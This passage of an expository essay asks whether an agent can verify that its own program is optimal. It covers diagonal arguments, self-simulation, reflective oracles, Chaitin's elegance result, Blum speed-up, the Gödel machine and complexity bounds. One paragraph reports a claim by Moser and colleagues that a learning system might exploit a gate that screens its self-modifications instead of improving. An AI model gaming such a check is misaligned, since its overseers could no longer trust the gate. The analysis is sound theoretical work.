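Another correct checker simulates M running a given program for D ticks and checks whether the program presses the good button. Suppose D is 1,000 and simulating one tick takes ten ticks on M. If B runs this checker on itself, the simulation reaches only about tick 100 by the deadline. By then the simulated B has started its own simulation, which has reached about tick 10. B therefore misses the deadline and earns 0. On a larger computer, the same checker could finish its simulation and correctly output that B is not optimal.

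Moser and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why a time limit blocks their construction. A gate that simulates each candidate for up to T steps takes more than T steps, so a candidate that runs the gate cannot finish within T steps. They use such limits to obtain a search method that works for a time-limited score. A later section covers this method.

The simulating checker can stop as soon as the program it is judging presses a button, so it needs only about 50 ticks to judge a program that presses the good button at tick 5. An agent with 1,000 ticks could therefore run the checker on many other programs, but not on B.

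In tasks with many actions, an agent may be able to run K in the background while it acts. To say when the contradiction returns in general, let B⁺ and B⁻ be two programs that run K on B's text exactly as B does, and act as B does until K answers. Both then ignore the answer. B⁺ acts as well as it can from then on, and B⁻ acts badly. B does what B⁻ does if the answer is "optimal", and what B⁺ does if it is "not optimal". Let V_opt be the highest value of any program in L_M. K must be wrong about B if

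V(B⁺, M, E) = V_opt > V(B⁻, M, E)

The equality means that the agent loses nothing by running K, so the best program must be able to spare all the time and memory that K uses. The inequality means that K returns its answer while the agent can still lose something by acting badly. The diagonal argument needs both conditions.

Without this slack, K can give the correct answer about B. If V(B⁺) is less than V_opt, B is not optimal regardless of K's output, so "not optimal" is correct. If K finishes only after the last action that matters, and running it does not reduce B's value, B is optimal and K can correctly output "optimal".

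Now suppose that each tick of delay reduces the reward for pressing the good button. The best program then presses it immediately, and any program that waits for K's verdict first does worse. K can correctly reject every such program, so the contradiction disappears. But an agent still cannot confirm that it is optimal before it acts, because waiting for the verdict makes it suboptimal.

Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, give a similar timing condition for a laboratory experiment that they propose. A photon enters a Mach–Zehnder interferometer, which splits light between two paths and recombines it. The phase setting on one path determines which of two detectors clicks. A controller runs a prediction program on a description of the whole experiment, including the controller itself, and then sets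 the phase so that the detector the program did not name will click. The setting has to take effect before the photon arrives:

T_flight ≥ T_ctrl + T_π + Δ

T_flight is the photon's travel time, T_ctrl is the time the controller needs to run the predictor and process its answer, T_π is the time the phase takes to settle, and Δ is a safety margin. An ordinary computer could also produce the contradiction, so quantum physics isn't essential to it.

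An experimenter who knows the predictor's time limit can lengthen the photon's path until there is enough time to run the predictor. Wani and colleagues can therefore defeat every predictor that has a deadline, provided that the class of experiments includes one with enough time and memory to run it. An agent on a fixed machine cannot extend its deadline or add memory, so a checker that is slow enough or large enough can be right about all the programs on that machine.

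### What a program can learn by simulating itself

A program that has its own text can also simulate itself, if it has enough memory. The physicist David Wolpert has used Kleene's theorem to argue that a computer could simulate a universe containing that computer. If a self-simulating program takes ten real ticks to simulate each tick, then after 1,000 ticks it has reproduced its first 100. The simulated copy has in turn reproduced its first ten. The program can study its past this way, but the simulation falls further behind as it runs.

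A program cannot find out what it will output by first running a complete simulation of itself. Suppose it waits for the simulated copy's output and then produces its own at tick T. The copy has the same text and input, so it also produces its output at its own tick T. A step-by-step simulation of T ticks takes at least T real ticks, and the program needs at least one more to read the result and output it. T would therefore have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible, so neither the program nor the copy ever produces an output.

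A program can sometimes learn about its future without simulating itself. The agent in the last section, for example, proves from its own code that it always takes the good action. A program can also compute its answer, store it and print it later. The argument rules out only programs that wait for a complete simulation of themselves.

Finite memory makes complete self-simulation harder still. A full record of 8 megabytes of memory generally takes 8 megabytes, which leaves no room for the program that updates the record. The record might fit if most of the memory is blank or follows a simple pattern, but an agent that uses its memory well may leave little of it blank.

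Philosophers discussed such limits well before anyone applied them to AI. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a calculating machine could not predict all of its own future, even in a world governed by classical physics. One difficulty is that the machine's state changes while it collects information about that state. This resembles the delay in self-simulation, though Popper was arguing against determinism.

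Donald MacKay made a different point in a 1960 paper on free choice. Suppose an observer can use the state of a person's brain to predict correctly what the person will choose. If the person hears the prediction and believes it, their brain is no longer in the state the observer used. The observer might find a prediction that would be correct if the person believed it. But MacKay argued that the person would not be mistaken to disbelieve it, because its truth depends on their believing it.

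MacKay's observer can keep a prediction accurate by not telling the person about it. Similarly, K′ can give a correct verdict on B because B never receives it. But K's verdict can't be kept from B, because B runs K.

Some limits on prediction do not depend on how computers work. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) defines an *inference device* by a mathematical structure shared by physical devices for observing, predicting and remembering. He proves that such devices have limits similar to the halting theorem, whatever the laws of physics. He also proves that no universe can contain more than one *strong inference device*, his counterpart to a universal Turing machine.

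His later paper, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), extends the framework to control. It derives the basic results from versions of Epimenides' paradox, in which a Cretan says that all Cretans are liars. The paper considers an agent who claims to be able to answer any yes-or-no question about some physical variable. This claim can fail when the variable is the agent's own answer. If the agent is asked "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", neither "yes" nor "no" is correct.

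A faster or more unusual computer could not answer that question correctly. But a device that fails on this question may still answer many others about itself, including whether a particular program it runs is optimal.

### Reflective oracles

The contradiction requires K to give B a definite answer, so it can disappear if the answers are random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano developed this idea to explain how agents could reason about each other. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If each player is a program that tries to predict its opponent by running the opponent's program, neither ever finishes.

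The economist Ken Binmore had described this problem in 1987. A universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while taking part in the game. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Giving the players an oracle that only decides whether ordinary programs halt doesn't help. Players who use it are no longer ordinary programs, so it cannot in general predict them.

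Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, propose an oracle that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. The programs may flip coins, so a question consists of a program m and a number p between 0 and 1, and asks whether m outputs 1 with probability greater than p. For programs that always finish with 0 or 1, the oracle O follows these rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, O answers 1.
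- If the probability is less than p, O answers 0.
- If the probability equals p, O may answer either way, or at random.

Suppose that m queries O about whether m outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of O's answer. If O answers 1 half the time, m also outputs 1 half the time, and the rules allow O to answer at random because the probability is exactly 1/2. No other behaviour is consistent. If m output 1 more than half the time, O would always answer 1 and m would always output 0. If m output 1 less than half the time, O would always answer 0 and m would always output 1.

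Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can follow these rules for all such programs at once. They use a *fixed-point theorem*, a result guaranteeing that some assignment of probabilities reproduces itself when the programs run with it. They then use the oracle to define an agent with two actions. Let u₀ and u₁ be the utilities, between 0 and 1, that the actions lead to. The agent asks whether a certain program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. That program samples the two utilities and outputs 1 with probability

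(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2

Averaged over any randomness in the environment, this is greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent takes action 1 if O answers 1 and action 0 if O answers 0, so it chooses the best action with one question, even if its environment contains other agents that reason about it. When several such agents play a game, they play a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy.

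This agent's choices are optimal by construction, and its designers can prove this. An agent that asks a reflective oracle whether it is optimal may learn less. For example, let B_p be a version of B that asks O whether B_p presses the good button with probability greater than p. B_p presses the bad button if O answers 1 and the good button if O answers 0.

For p = 0.9, O has to answer 1 with probability 0.1, so B_p presses the good button exactly 90% of the time. This is not optimal, because an optimal agent in the button task presses the good button with probability 1. For p = 1, O must always answer 0. If it sometimes answered 1, the agent would press the good button with probability below 1, and O would then have to answer 0 every time, which is a contradiction. The agent with p = 1 therefore always presses the good button and is optimal.

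However, O also answers 0 about every agent whose probability of pressing the good button is below 1, so this answer doesn't tell the agent whether it is optimal. An agent is exactly optimal when its value equals the highest possible value, but the rules do not require an informative answer when the probability equals p. Reflective oracles make the self-reference consistent, but they do not provide the exact checker that the diagonal argument ruled out.

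No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, prove that a *limit-computable* one exists. For each question, a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the oracle's probability of answering 1, but there is no general way to know when a guess is close enough. The program starts with a few questions and rough probabilities. It runs the programs in the questions for a limited number of steps and rejects any set of answers that these runs contradict. It then adds more questions, runs the programs for longer and makes the probabilities more precise, revising earlier choices if necessary.

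Reflective oracles are also too weak to solve the halting problem. If one could use any reflective oracle to decide whether programs halt, one could also use it to compute the limit-computable oracle. Leike and colleagues derive another contradiction from this, using a program that computes what the oracle would answer about it and does the opposite. Because the oracle can answer randomly when the probability equals p, its answers don't contain the information needed to decide halting.

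Their paper's title refers to a problem about learning. A Bayesian agent can learn to predict other agents only if its prior gives their actual strategies positive probability. When agents reason about each other, the strategies they consider need to include the ones that this reasoning recommends. With a reflective oracle, one can define a large class of strategies that includes all computable strategies and the best responses to uncertainty about the class.

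*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends this work and uses it to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own strategy. A program can estimate the probability of one of its outputs by querying whether it exceeds 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Each query halves the range of possible values, and the program never has to simulate itself. Wyeth and colleagues note that the program still can't determine the probability exactly, so it can't use the estimate to produce a contradiction.

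*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that similar oracles exist for agents that learn about a universe they are part of. Kusum's *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) explains why random answers help. With an ordinary deterministic oracle, the best predictor for a natural class of hypotheses is too hard to compute. A stronger oracle makes it computable but also enlarges the class, and the best predictor for the larger class is again too hard to compute. With a reflective oracle, the class can include its own optimal predictor. "Optimal" here means that no hypothesis in the class can outperform the predictor by more than a bounded total amount, which is weaker than bounded optimality.

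These results show that an agent can in principle reason about a world that contains itself. But an agent on a real machine can't use them to verify that it is optimal, because the machine can only approximate the oracle, and the agent generally can't tell how good the approximation is.

### Checkers for agents that people would build

No engineer would want an agent that deliberately acts badly when it learns that it is optimal. Moser et al. and Wani et al. both say their theorems concern the worst case. A checker that fails on B might still be right about every chess program ever written. The diagonal argument rules out only checkers that must answer correctly about every program, including those that run the checker and have enough time to act on its answer.

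A checker that may also answer "unknown" can avoid the contradiction. If B presses the good button when it receives this answer, B is optimal, but K has not given a false answer. Such a checker could be useful if it gave definite answers about the programs people care about, though the diagonal argument does not show how to build one.

A designer can also prevent an agent from using the checker's verdict during the task. Wani and colleagues call a controller *Gödel-safe* with respect to an outcome if its analysis of its own program cannot affect that outcome during the same run. The controller may still respond to its sensors, and it may record the analysis or use it to configure later runs. Systems that correct errors in quantum computers in real time already meet this condition, because their decoding programs process measurements and do not read their own code. Enforcing the condition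 in hardware may be easier than searching programs for calls to K, because a program might contain a disguised copy of K.

But an agent can contradict its checker without being perverse. Suppose an agent C has two ways of playing a long game, g₀ and g₁. Both play the opening equally well, but only g₁ plays the rest optimally. C starts with g₀ and runs K on its own text in the background, using spare time and memory. If K outputs "optimal", C keeps using g₀. If K outputs "not optimal", C switches to g₁ before the difference matters.

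This is a sensible way to use a checker, since an agent that learns it is not optimal should try to improve. But K is wrong about C either way, because C continues with g₀ and is not optimal if K outputs "optimal", and switches to g₁ and is optimal if K outputs "not optimal".

Machine learning could produce similar behaviour without anyone intending it. Moser and colleagues argue that a system that learns which changes a gate accepts may exploit the gate instead of improving. The risk is plausible, but a system that has learned to roughly predict a gate's decisions won't necessarily do the exact opposite of what the gate decides. The theorems don't establish how often real gates would fail this way.

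C can avoid the contradiction by running K on the text of g₀ instead of its own. Since g₀ doesn't call K, its optimality doesn't depend on what C does with the answer. A checker designed for programs like g₀ could therefore answer correctly, and C could then switch to g₁. But that answer would apply to g₀ running on M by itself. A proof that C is optimal would also have to show that switching to g₁ makes the rest of C's play optimal and that running the checker never takes time or memory that C needs for the game.

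## Proving that a program is optimal

A proof in a *formal theory* can certify that a particular program is optimal. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a program to check each step of a proof. A program can therefore list all the theory's theorems by generating every possible proof in order of length. A theory is *sound* if it proves nothing false. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that every sound formal theory containing basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Some of these statements are about which program is best, and the simplest examples are about program length.

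### The shortest program

In *Elegant Lisp Programs*, Chaitin calls a program *elegant* if no shorter program has the same output. For example, a program that stores a million digits of π and prints them is not elegant, because a much shorter program can calculate them. Every output that some program can produce has at least one elegant program. Chaitin measures length in characters and uses Lisp, a language in which a program is an expression and running it means finding the expression's value.

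He proves that a sound theory can establish elegance only for programs up to about the theory's own size. Treat the theory as a Lisp expression, N characters long, that lists its theorems. Chaitin wraps exactly 410 more characters around this expression to make a program W, which does the following:

1. Measure the length of the theory and add 410. The result, N + 410, is W's own length.
2. Run the theory for longer and longer periods, and collect its theorems of the form "the expression e is elegant".
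3. Stop at the first such e that is longer than N + 410 characters.
4. Evaluate e and return its value.

If W found such an e, W would return the same value as e despite being shorter. Then e would not be elegant, and the theory would have proved something false. So if the theory is sound, W searches forever, and the theory never proves that an expression longer than N + 410 characters is elegant. Since there are infinitely many elegant expressions, almost all of them have no proof of elegance in that theory.

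Unlike the programs in the last section, which needed their whole text, W needs only its own length. Chaitin based the argument on Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the first positive integer that nobody can name in fewer than a billion words" names that integer in far fewer words.

Suppose an agent is a Lisp program of this kind and stores the theory in which it reasons. If the rest of the program takes more than 410 characters, the agent cannot prove in that theory that its whole program is elegant, even if it is. The agent could read its own text and adopt a new axiom, "the program with this text is elegant". Chaitin's bound allows this because the enlarged theory contains the text and is therefore longer than the program, but the agent would be assuming what it needed to prove.

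A longer theory is not necessarily stronger or able to certify longer programs. N + 410 is only an upper limit on the length of the programs a theory can prove elegant, and adding irrelevant axioms raises that limit without helping to prove any program elegant. Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, argues against equating length with strength when interpreting a closely related theorem. For each theory, that theorem gives a constant c such that the theory cannot prove, of any number, that the smallest program printing it is larger than c. Raatikainen shows that for any given theory one can number the Turing machines so that c is zero. He concludes that the constant reflects how one codes the machines, not how much the theory can prove.

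Elegance is also different from bounded optimality. An elegant chess program might take centuries to choose a move, while a longer program with a table of openings might play well. Chaitin's result depends on setting no limit on running time. If a shorter program counts only when it produces the output within T steps, one can check every shorter program by running each for T steps.

Compilers translate programs from one language into another and often try to make them smaller, but no compiler can always produce the shortest equivalent program. Among programs that take no input and print nothing, all those that run forever are equivalent. In a typical machine language, the shortest of them is a single instruction that jumps back to itself. A perfect compiler would turn every such program that runs forever into this instruction, and would never turn a program that halts into it. Compiling a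 program would therefore show whether it halts, which would solve the halting problem, and no program can do that. Computer scientists jokingly call this result the full employment theorem for compiler writers, because there will always be a better compiler to write. The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is the shortest.

### Functions with no fastest program

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some functions have no fastest program, even though every output has a shortest one. His proof uses a definition of computational cost that doesn't depend on any particular machine. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2005), a cost measure has to meet two conditions. The cost of running a program on an input must be defined exactly when the program halts on that input, and some program must be able to decide whether the cost equals a given number. Running time and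 memory use both meet these conditions.

Blum's *speed-up theorem* is that for every computable function r there is a computable function f with the following property. If a program computes f in time T(x), another program computes f in some time T′(x) such that

r(x, T′(x)) ≤ T(x) for all but finitely many inputs x

If r(x, y) = 2^y, then T′(x) is at most the base-2 logarithm of T(x). Where one program takes 2^1000 steps, the faster one takes at most 1,000. The theorem also applies to the faster program, so a third program is faster still, and so on without end. Weisstein points out in *Blum's Speed-Up Theorem* that no program for such a function is even nearly optimal.

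The proof constructs f so that every program for it is slow, but some are much slower than others. The version in *Ten Years of Speedup* (van Emde Boas, 1975) works roughly as follows. Number all programs 0, 1, 2, ..., and choose time limits p_0(x), p_1(x), p_2(x), ..., each far smaller than the one before when x is large. To compute f(x), run each program j from 0 to x for p_j(x) steps. If program j finishes and was not crossed off at a smaller input, make f(x) larger than its output and cross it off.

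Crossing off program j ensures that it doesn't compute f. So if program j computes f, it must take more than p_j(x) steps on every input x from j onwards. Each program is crossed off at most once, so for any number u larger than j, programs 0 to u − 1 no longer affect f beyond some input. A faster program for f can store the values of f up to that input in a table, and afterwards ignore these programs and their large time limits. If the time limits shrink quickly enough, it is faster than program j by the required factor.

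There is no general way to compute how long the table must be. One can narrow the choice to a finite list of about equally fast programs, but some of them give a few wrong answers. Blum proved that, for a large enough r, no method can turn every program for f into one that is faster by r. The speed-up may also be useless in practice. Van Emde Boas mentions the objection that a program that is faster only on inputs beyond 10^1000 is worthless to anyone computing f.

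An endless series of speed-ups needs infinitely many programs, so it cannot occur on a machine that runs only finitely many. The tables that make the programs faster eventually no longer fit in memory. A finite collection may still lack a program that is fastest on every input, because one program can be faster on some inputs and slower on others. Bounded optimality avoids this problem by giving each program a single value, V(l, M, E), so at least one program in a finite collection has the highest value. But if the machine could run programs of any length, a task that rewarded speed might have no optimal program. An agent could then correctly conclude that its program was not optimal, but it could never switch to one that was.

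### What a theory can prove about speed

To replace a program safely with a faster one, a programmer needs to know that both compute the same function. Two programs are *provably equivalent* in a theory if the theory proves that they compute the same function. *Optimization Among Provably Equivalent Programs* (Young, 1975) studies how good a program can be compared with the programs provably equivalent to it. The answer depends on which program for the function one starts with.

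Young proved that anyone can turn a program for a function into another program for the same function that is nearly optimal among its provable equivalents. There is a single computable function r such that, if T_new is the running time of the new program and T is that of any program provably equivalent to it,

T_new(x) ≤ r(x, T(x)) for all but finitely many x

This is true even of functions that have no fastest program. Blum's much faster programs still exist for these functions, but the theory cannot prove that they are equivalent to the new program.

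Young also showed how to construct programs with the opposite property. An algorithm can turn any program provably equivalent to one of these into a far faster one, and the theory proves that the new program is equivalent to the old one and faster. Sachse-Åkerlind (1983), in *Provable Conditions in Computational Complexity Theory*, notes that Young's proof seems to work only for programs that the theory can prove always halt.

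Even a task as simple as squaring a number has programs that can be provably sped up by large amounts forever without reaching the usual method. All such programs must be slow, because the usual method leaves no room for enormous speed-ups. They can exist because, as Sachse-Åkerlind shows, for any function and any computable time limit, one can construct a program for the function such that every program provably equivalent to it exceeds the limit on all but finitely many inputs.

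So whether squaring can be sped up has no single answer if every improvement must come with a proof. In Young's results, optimality depends on the program and on what a theory can prove about it, as well as on the function. An agent that asks whether its program is optimal also needs to say which programs it is comparing its own with. If it considers only those it can prove equivalent, its program may be optimal among them and still be far slower than other programs for the same function.

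A program can also be nearly optimal without the theory being able to prove it. Young proved that such programs exist, and Sachse-Åkerlind constructs one from any program q. Let r be any computable speed-up factor, and let g be a function from Blum's theorem in which every program can be speeded up by more than r. The new program q′ has its own text, by Kleene's construction, and does the following on an input x:

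1. List the theory's theorems, using only about log x squares of tape, until the space is full.
2. Look for the theorem "some program that computes the same function as q′ is optimal to within r".
3. If the theorem is not on the list, do what q does.
4. If it is, compute g(x).

Suppose the theory proved this theorem. The theorem would then appear on the list for every large enough x, so q′ would compute g on all of these inputs. But no program that does this is optimal to within r, so the theorem would be false. A sound theory therefore never proves it, and q′ always does what q does. Listing the theorems takes very little extra memory, so if q is close enough to the best possible program, q′ is also nearly optimal, but the theory cannot prove that it is.

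A person can follow this argument and conclude that q′ is nearly as good as q. The argument assumes that the theory is sound, which the theory itself can't prove. A stronger theory with this assumption as an axiom could prove that q′ and q are equivalent, but one could then construct another program for which the stronger theory also fails. Sachse-Åkerlind argues that we can only hope people don't naturally write such programs.

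An agent's program can likewise be optimal without a given sound theory being able to prove it. The agent A_x described earlier takes the good action until a simulated machine x halts, and is optimal exactly if x never halts. If a sound theory could prove the optimality of every optimal A_x, one could decide whether any machine x halts by running x while listing the theory's theorems, until either x halted or "A_x is optimal" appeared. Since this is impossible, some A_x is optimal but has no proof of its optimality in that theory.

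A program may run well within a time limit even though the theory cannot prove that it does. Sachse-Åkerlind's survey includes a result by Juris Hartmanis and John Hopcroft, who constructed a Turing machine that takes n² steps on inputs of length n, although the theory cannot prove that it always takes fewer than 2^n. Hartmanis also compared the problems that machines can solve within a time limit with those that can be solved by machines that provably keep to it. For some time limits, the second group leaves out some problems in the first.

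Memory limits are easier to deal with. Hartmanis showed that, for a natural class of memory limits, any problem that can be solved within the limit can be solved by a program that provably keeps to it. A programmer can add a guard that stops a program if it tries to use too much memory. The guarded program provably keeps to the limit, and it gives the same answers as the original if the original keeps to the limit. So it can be easier to build a program that provably keeps to a limit than to prove that an existing one does. But the theory may not be able to prove that the two programs are equivalent, so the guard doesn't prove anything about the original.

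### The Gödel machine

The design that comes closest to an agent proving itself optimal is the *Gödel machine*, which Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, describes in detail. It is an agent that rewrites its program when it finds a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile. Its initial program has two parts. One part acts in the environment, usually not optimally, and the other searches for proofs. (The proof search uses universal search, a method whose running time is within a constant factor of the best possible in a certain sense.)

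The program contains axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the environment, the resources that computing and acting use, and the utility function. Utility is the expected reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime, although Schmidhuber allows other definitions. If the environment is not fully known, the axioms include the rules of probability.

The proof searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a *switchprog*, which is a program that can rewrite the agent's software, and an attempted proof. It looks for a *target theorem* of this form:

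u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t)

If the agent doesn't switch, it keeps running its current program, including the proof searcher. When the searcher finds a target theorem, it checks that there is still time to act before t, waits until t, and hands control to the switchprog. The switchprog can rewrite nearly everything, including the proof searcher.

The proof only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the few steps that the change takes. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, the environment rewards the agent for repeatedly pressing a lever. If the initial program begins with a long set-up phase that brings no reward, a short proof may show that the agent should stop the set-up and press the lever.

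The agent can also read part of its memory and add the contents to its proof as a theorem. This lets it use facts about its current state without deriving them from its initial state. But some parts of memory, such as the pointer to the current instruction, change while the agent reads them, so the reading routine first checks whether a part will stay the same long enough to read.

Under Schmidhuber's *Global Optimality Theorem*, if the axioms are consistent, then whenever the agent switches to a rewrite because of a target theorem, switching has a higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative later. This is because not switching means continuing the search, so its utility already takes into account every alternative that the search would later find and adopt. If waiting for one of these alternatives were better, the target theorem would be false.

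The theorem assumes more than Schmidhuber states, because consistent axioms can still have false consequences. For instance, if the axioms describe the hardware incorrectly, the agent may correctly derive that a harmful change is useful. The axioms must be true of the actual machine and environment, or at least not imply a false target theorem. The agent cannot independently check this, because all its proofs start from these axioms.

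Even with true axioms, the theorem doesn't imply that the agent's program is optimal, because it compares the rewrite only with continuing the search, not with every program the machine can run. Suppose continuing the search would earn 60 points on average, the rewrite would earn 70, and another program would earn 90. If the search would never find a proof that justifies switching to the 90-point program, that program doesn't affect the value of continuing. The target theorem is true because 70 is greater than 60, so the agent switches. The rewrite is "globally optimal" in Schmidhuber's sense even though it earns 20 points less than the best program.

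The agent can't infer anything definite from failing to find a target theorem. Its program may be the best possible, a better one may exist without a proof that switching to it is worthwhile, or such a proof may exist but the search hasn't reached it yet. Schmidhuber acknowledges that even with unlimited computing resources, the agent must ignore improvements that it can't prove useful. With limited resources, it must also ignore those whose proofs take too much time or memory.

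The agent might prove that it should delete its proof searcher and spend its remaining time on the task. This would show that further searching was not worth the time. But a better program might still exist that the agent would take too long to find. Bounded optimality counts such a program because it ignores how long a program takes to find. The Gödel machine instead decides what to do from its current state, when it may already have spent much of its lifetime searching.

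Schmidhuber also considers a weaker target theorem, with "at least as high" in place of "higher". The agent then switches programs as soon as it can prove that the change won't make things worse. It can therefore move between equally good programs, but it still doesn't compare them with every other program.

If a Gödel machine's axioms describe M, E and U, its language can express the statement that no program on M has a higher value than the agent's own. But the machine is designed to search for improvements, not for a proof of this statement. *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, an earlier paper by Schmidhuber, leaves open which generally useful theorems a designer should add as axioms so that the search doesn't have to prove them from scratch. A theorem that puts an upper limit on the value of any program on M would help an agent find out whether it is optimal,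 but somebody would have to prove the theorem before a designer could add it.

### Proof by exhaustion

On finite hardware, a proof of optimality always exists for an optimal program if the task is finite too. Suppose that M can run finitely many programs, that the task ends after a fixed number of ticks, and that E contains finitely many environments that a program can simulate exactly, with known probabilities and utilities that are ordinary fractions. One can then write a proof as follows:

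1. Take each program l in L_M, and write out what happens at every tick when M runs it in each environment.
2. Calculate V(l, M, E) from the resulting histories.
3. Compare all the values.

Each step is simple arithmetic or an application of the rules of M, so even a fairly weak theory is enough to check it. The finished proof either shows that the agent's program is optimal or identifies a better one, so the true but unprovable statements described above cannot arise here. Those statements depend on programs that run without limit or on infinitely many inputs.

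But the proof has to cover every program, and the chess computer has so many possible programs that no computer could store the whole proof. The number of programs has about 20 million digits, while the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

The agent wouldn't have to store the whole proof at once. It could examine one program at a time, remember the best value so far, and erase everything else. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has an instruction for deleting theorems so that storage doesn't necessarily limit the length of a proof. But this doesn't save enough memory for the chess computer. The text of a single rival program can take up all 8 megabytes, which leaves no room for the code that simulates it, the rival's working data or a description of the opponents.

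Erasing each line of a proof by exhaustion after using it doesn't save time either. *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* treats a theory as a program that lists theorems, and measures the length of a proof by how long the program takes to write out the theorem. By that measure, the proof is just as long when the agent erases lines. Even a computer that examined 10^100 programs per second would need so many seconds that the number has about 20 million digits. If the program memory held only 20 bits, there would be about a million programs, and an ordinary computer could examine them all. Researchers have completed exhaustive proofs for some very small machines.

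The proof also needs an exact description of the task. For the chess computer, this means a program that reproduces how each grandmaster would reply in every game. If the description were slightly wrong, the proof might establish that a program is optimal against opponents who play differently from the real grandmasters.

A proof may be much shorter if it can deal with many programs at once. For example, all programs that lose on time before making a move have the same value, so one argument can cover them all. The earlier proof about the agent that always takes the good action is short because one argument covers every program, namely that no program can get more reward than that action gives. A comparable proof for chess would need a reason why no 8-megabyte program can score higher against these grandmasters, and nobody has found one.

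## How hard the question is on finite hardware

Real computers have finite memory, so the undecidability results above don't apply to them, and the exhaustive comparison in the last section can in principle settle whether a program is optimal. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) reports that Melo and colleagues made the same point about AI safety in 2025, arguing that exhaustive checking can settle whether a system is safe if it always halts and operates over a finite domain.

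That comparison relied on a task that ends after a fixed time and environments that a program can simulate exactly. It also works for an endless task if there are only finitely many *joint states*, each consisting of the contents of the agent's memory and the state of the environment. An agent with 20 bits of memory in an environment with 1,000 states has about a billion joint states. If nothing is random, the agent and environment must eventually return to an earlier joint state and then repeat a cycle forever. One can therefore calculate the value of an endless history from the part before the cycle and one pass through the cycle. If the environment is random, one can usually find the value by solving a system of linear equations, one for each joint state.

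Verifying optimality also requires comparing values exactly. Suppose a machine can run only two programs. The first earns 1. The second earns 1 + 2^(−n) if a certain Turing machine x halts after n steps, and 1 if x never halts. We can calculate the second program's earnings to any desired precision by running x for long enough. But the first program is optimal if and only if x never halts, so no method can correctly decide for every x whether the first program is optimal. This problem doesn't arise if the rewards and probabilities are ordinary fractions written out in full.

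When a task meets these conditions, optimality is decidable, and the question is how much computation deciding it takes. Comparing programs one at a time is infeasible for the 8-megabyte chess computer, though a faster method might exist. Complexity theory can give strong reasons to think that no such method exists, but only for families of tasks and machines that grow without limit. A hardness result therefore means that no method is fast for the whole family, and a particular member may still be easy.

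### A task in which the agent may pass

Verifying that a program is optimal can be hard even when scoring any single program is easy. One example uses a logical formula F with n true-or-false variables. The agent receives no percepts and either prints a value for every variable or passes. It earns 1 if the values make F true, 0 if they make F false, and 0.5 if it passes. Its machine has enough memory and time for a program that stores and prints any n values.

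The program that always passes earns 0.5, and it is optimal exactly when F is *unsatisfiable*, meaning that no assignment of values makes F true. This is because the program that prints a satisfying assignment earns 1 if one exists, and otherwise no program can earn more than 0.5. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete, so verifying optimality is coNP-hard.

Scoring a program in this task only requires running it and putting the printed values into F. The difficulty comes from the number of alternative programs. If F has 300 variables, an assignment fits into 38 bytes, but there are about 2 × 10^90 of them. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method gives the right answer for every F.

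One assignment that makes F true is enough to prove that passing is not optimal, but a certificate that passing is optimal has to rule out every assignment and may have to be very long. *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, 2026) describes a theorem by Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow that a proof system whose proofs are easy to check can have short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas only if NP equals coNP. Few complexity theorists believe that NP equals coNP. So although a certificate exists for every optimal program on finite hardware, some certificates are probably too long for anyone to write down.

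The choice of proof system may also matter. Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák conjectured that for every proof system, another one has much shorter proofs of some facts. If they are right, an agent that searches for a certificate in one system may miss a short certificate in another.

Checking only that a program is nearly optimal isn't necessarily easier. Suppose that passing earns 0.01 instead of 0.5. The passing program is then either optimal or earns a hundredth of what the best program earns. Any method that decides whether it earns at least half of the maximum would also decide whether F is satisfiable.

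### Simulating a machine in limited memory

The agent A_x described earlier simulates a Turing machine x. It earns 1 in every period until x halts, and nothing afterwards. Suppose its record of x has to fit into s bits. If x needs more space, A_x abandons the simulation and keeps taking the action that earns 1. A_x is therefore optimal exactly if x does not halt within the available space.

This is decidable because the simulation has at most 2^s different records, so it must halt, run out of space or start repeating within 2^s steps. A checker can simulate x while counting the steps, which takes about 2s bits of memory, so the question is in PSPACE. Deciding whether a machine halts within a given amount of space is a standard PSPACE-complete problem, and every instance of it can be turned into a question about some A_x. Verifying optimality is therefore PSPACE-hard as s grows.

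The difficulty here is in scoring A_x itself, rather than in comparing too many rivals as in the formula task. The comparison is trivial because no program can earn more than the good action does. But x might, for example, count through all the binary numbers that fit in its space and halt at the last one, which takes roughly 2^s steps to simulate. A person who read the rules of this x could tell without running it that it would halt, but if P differs from PSPACE, no method can do this quickly for every x.

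### Finding, verifying and approximating

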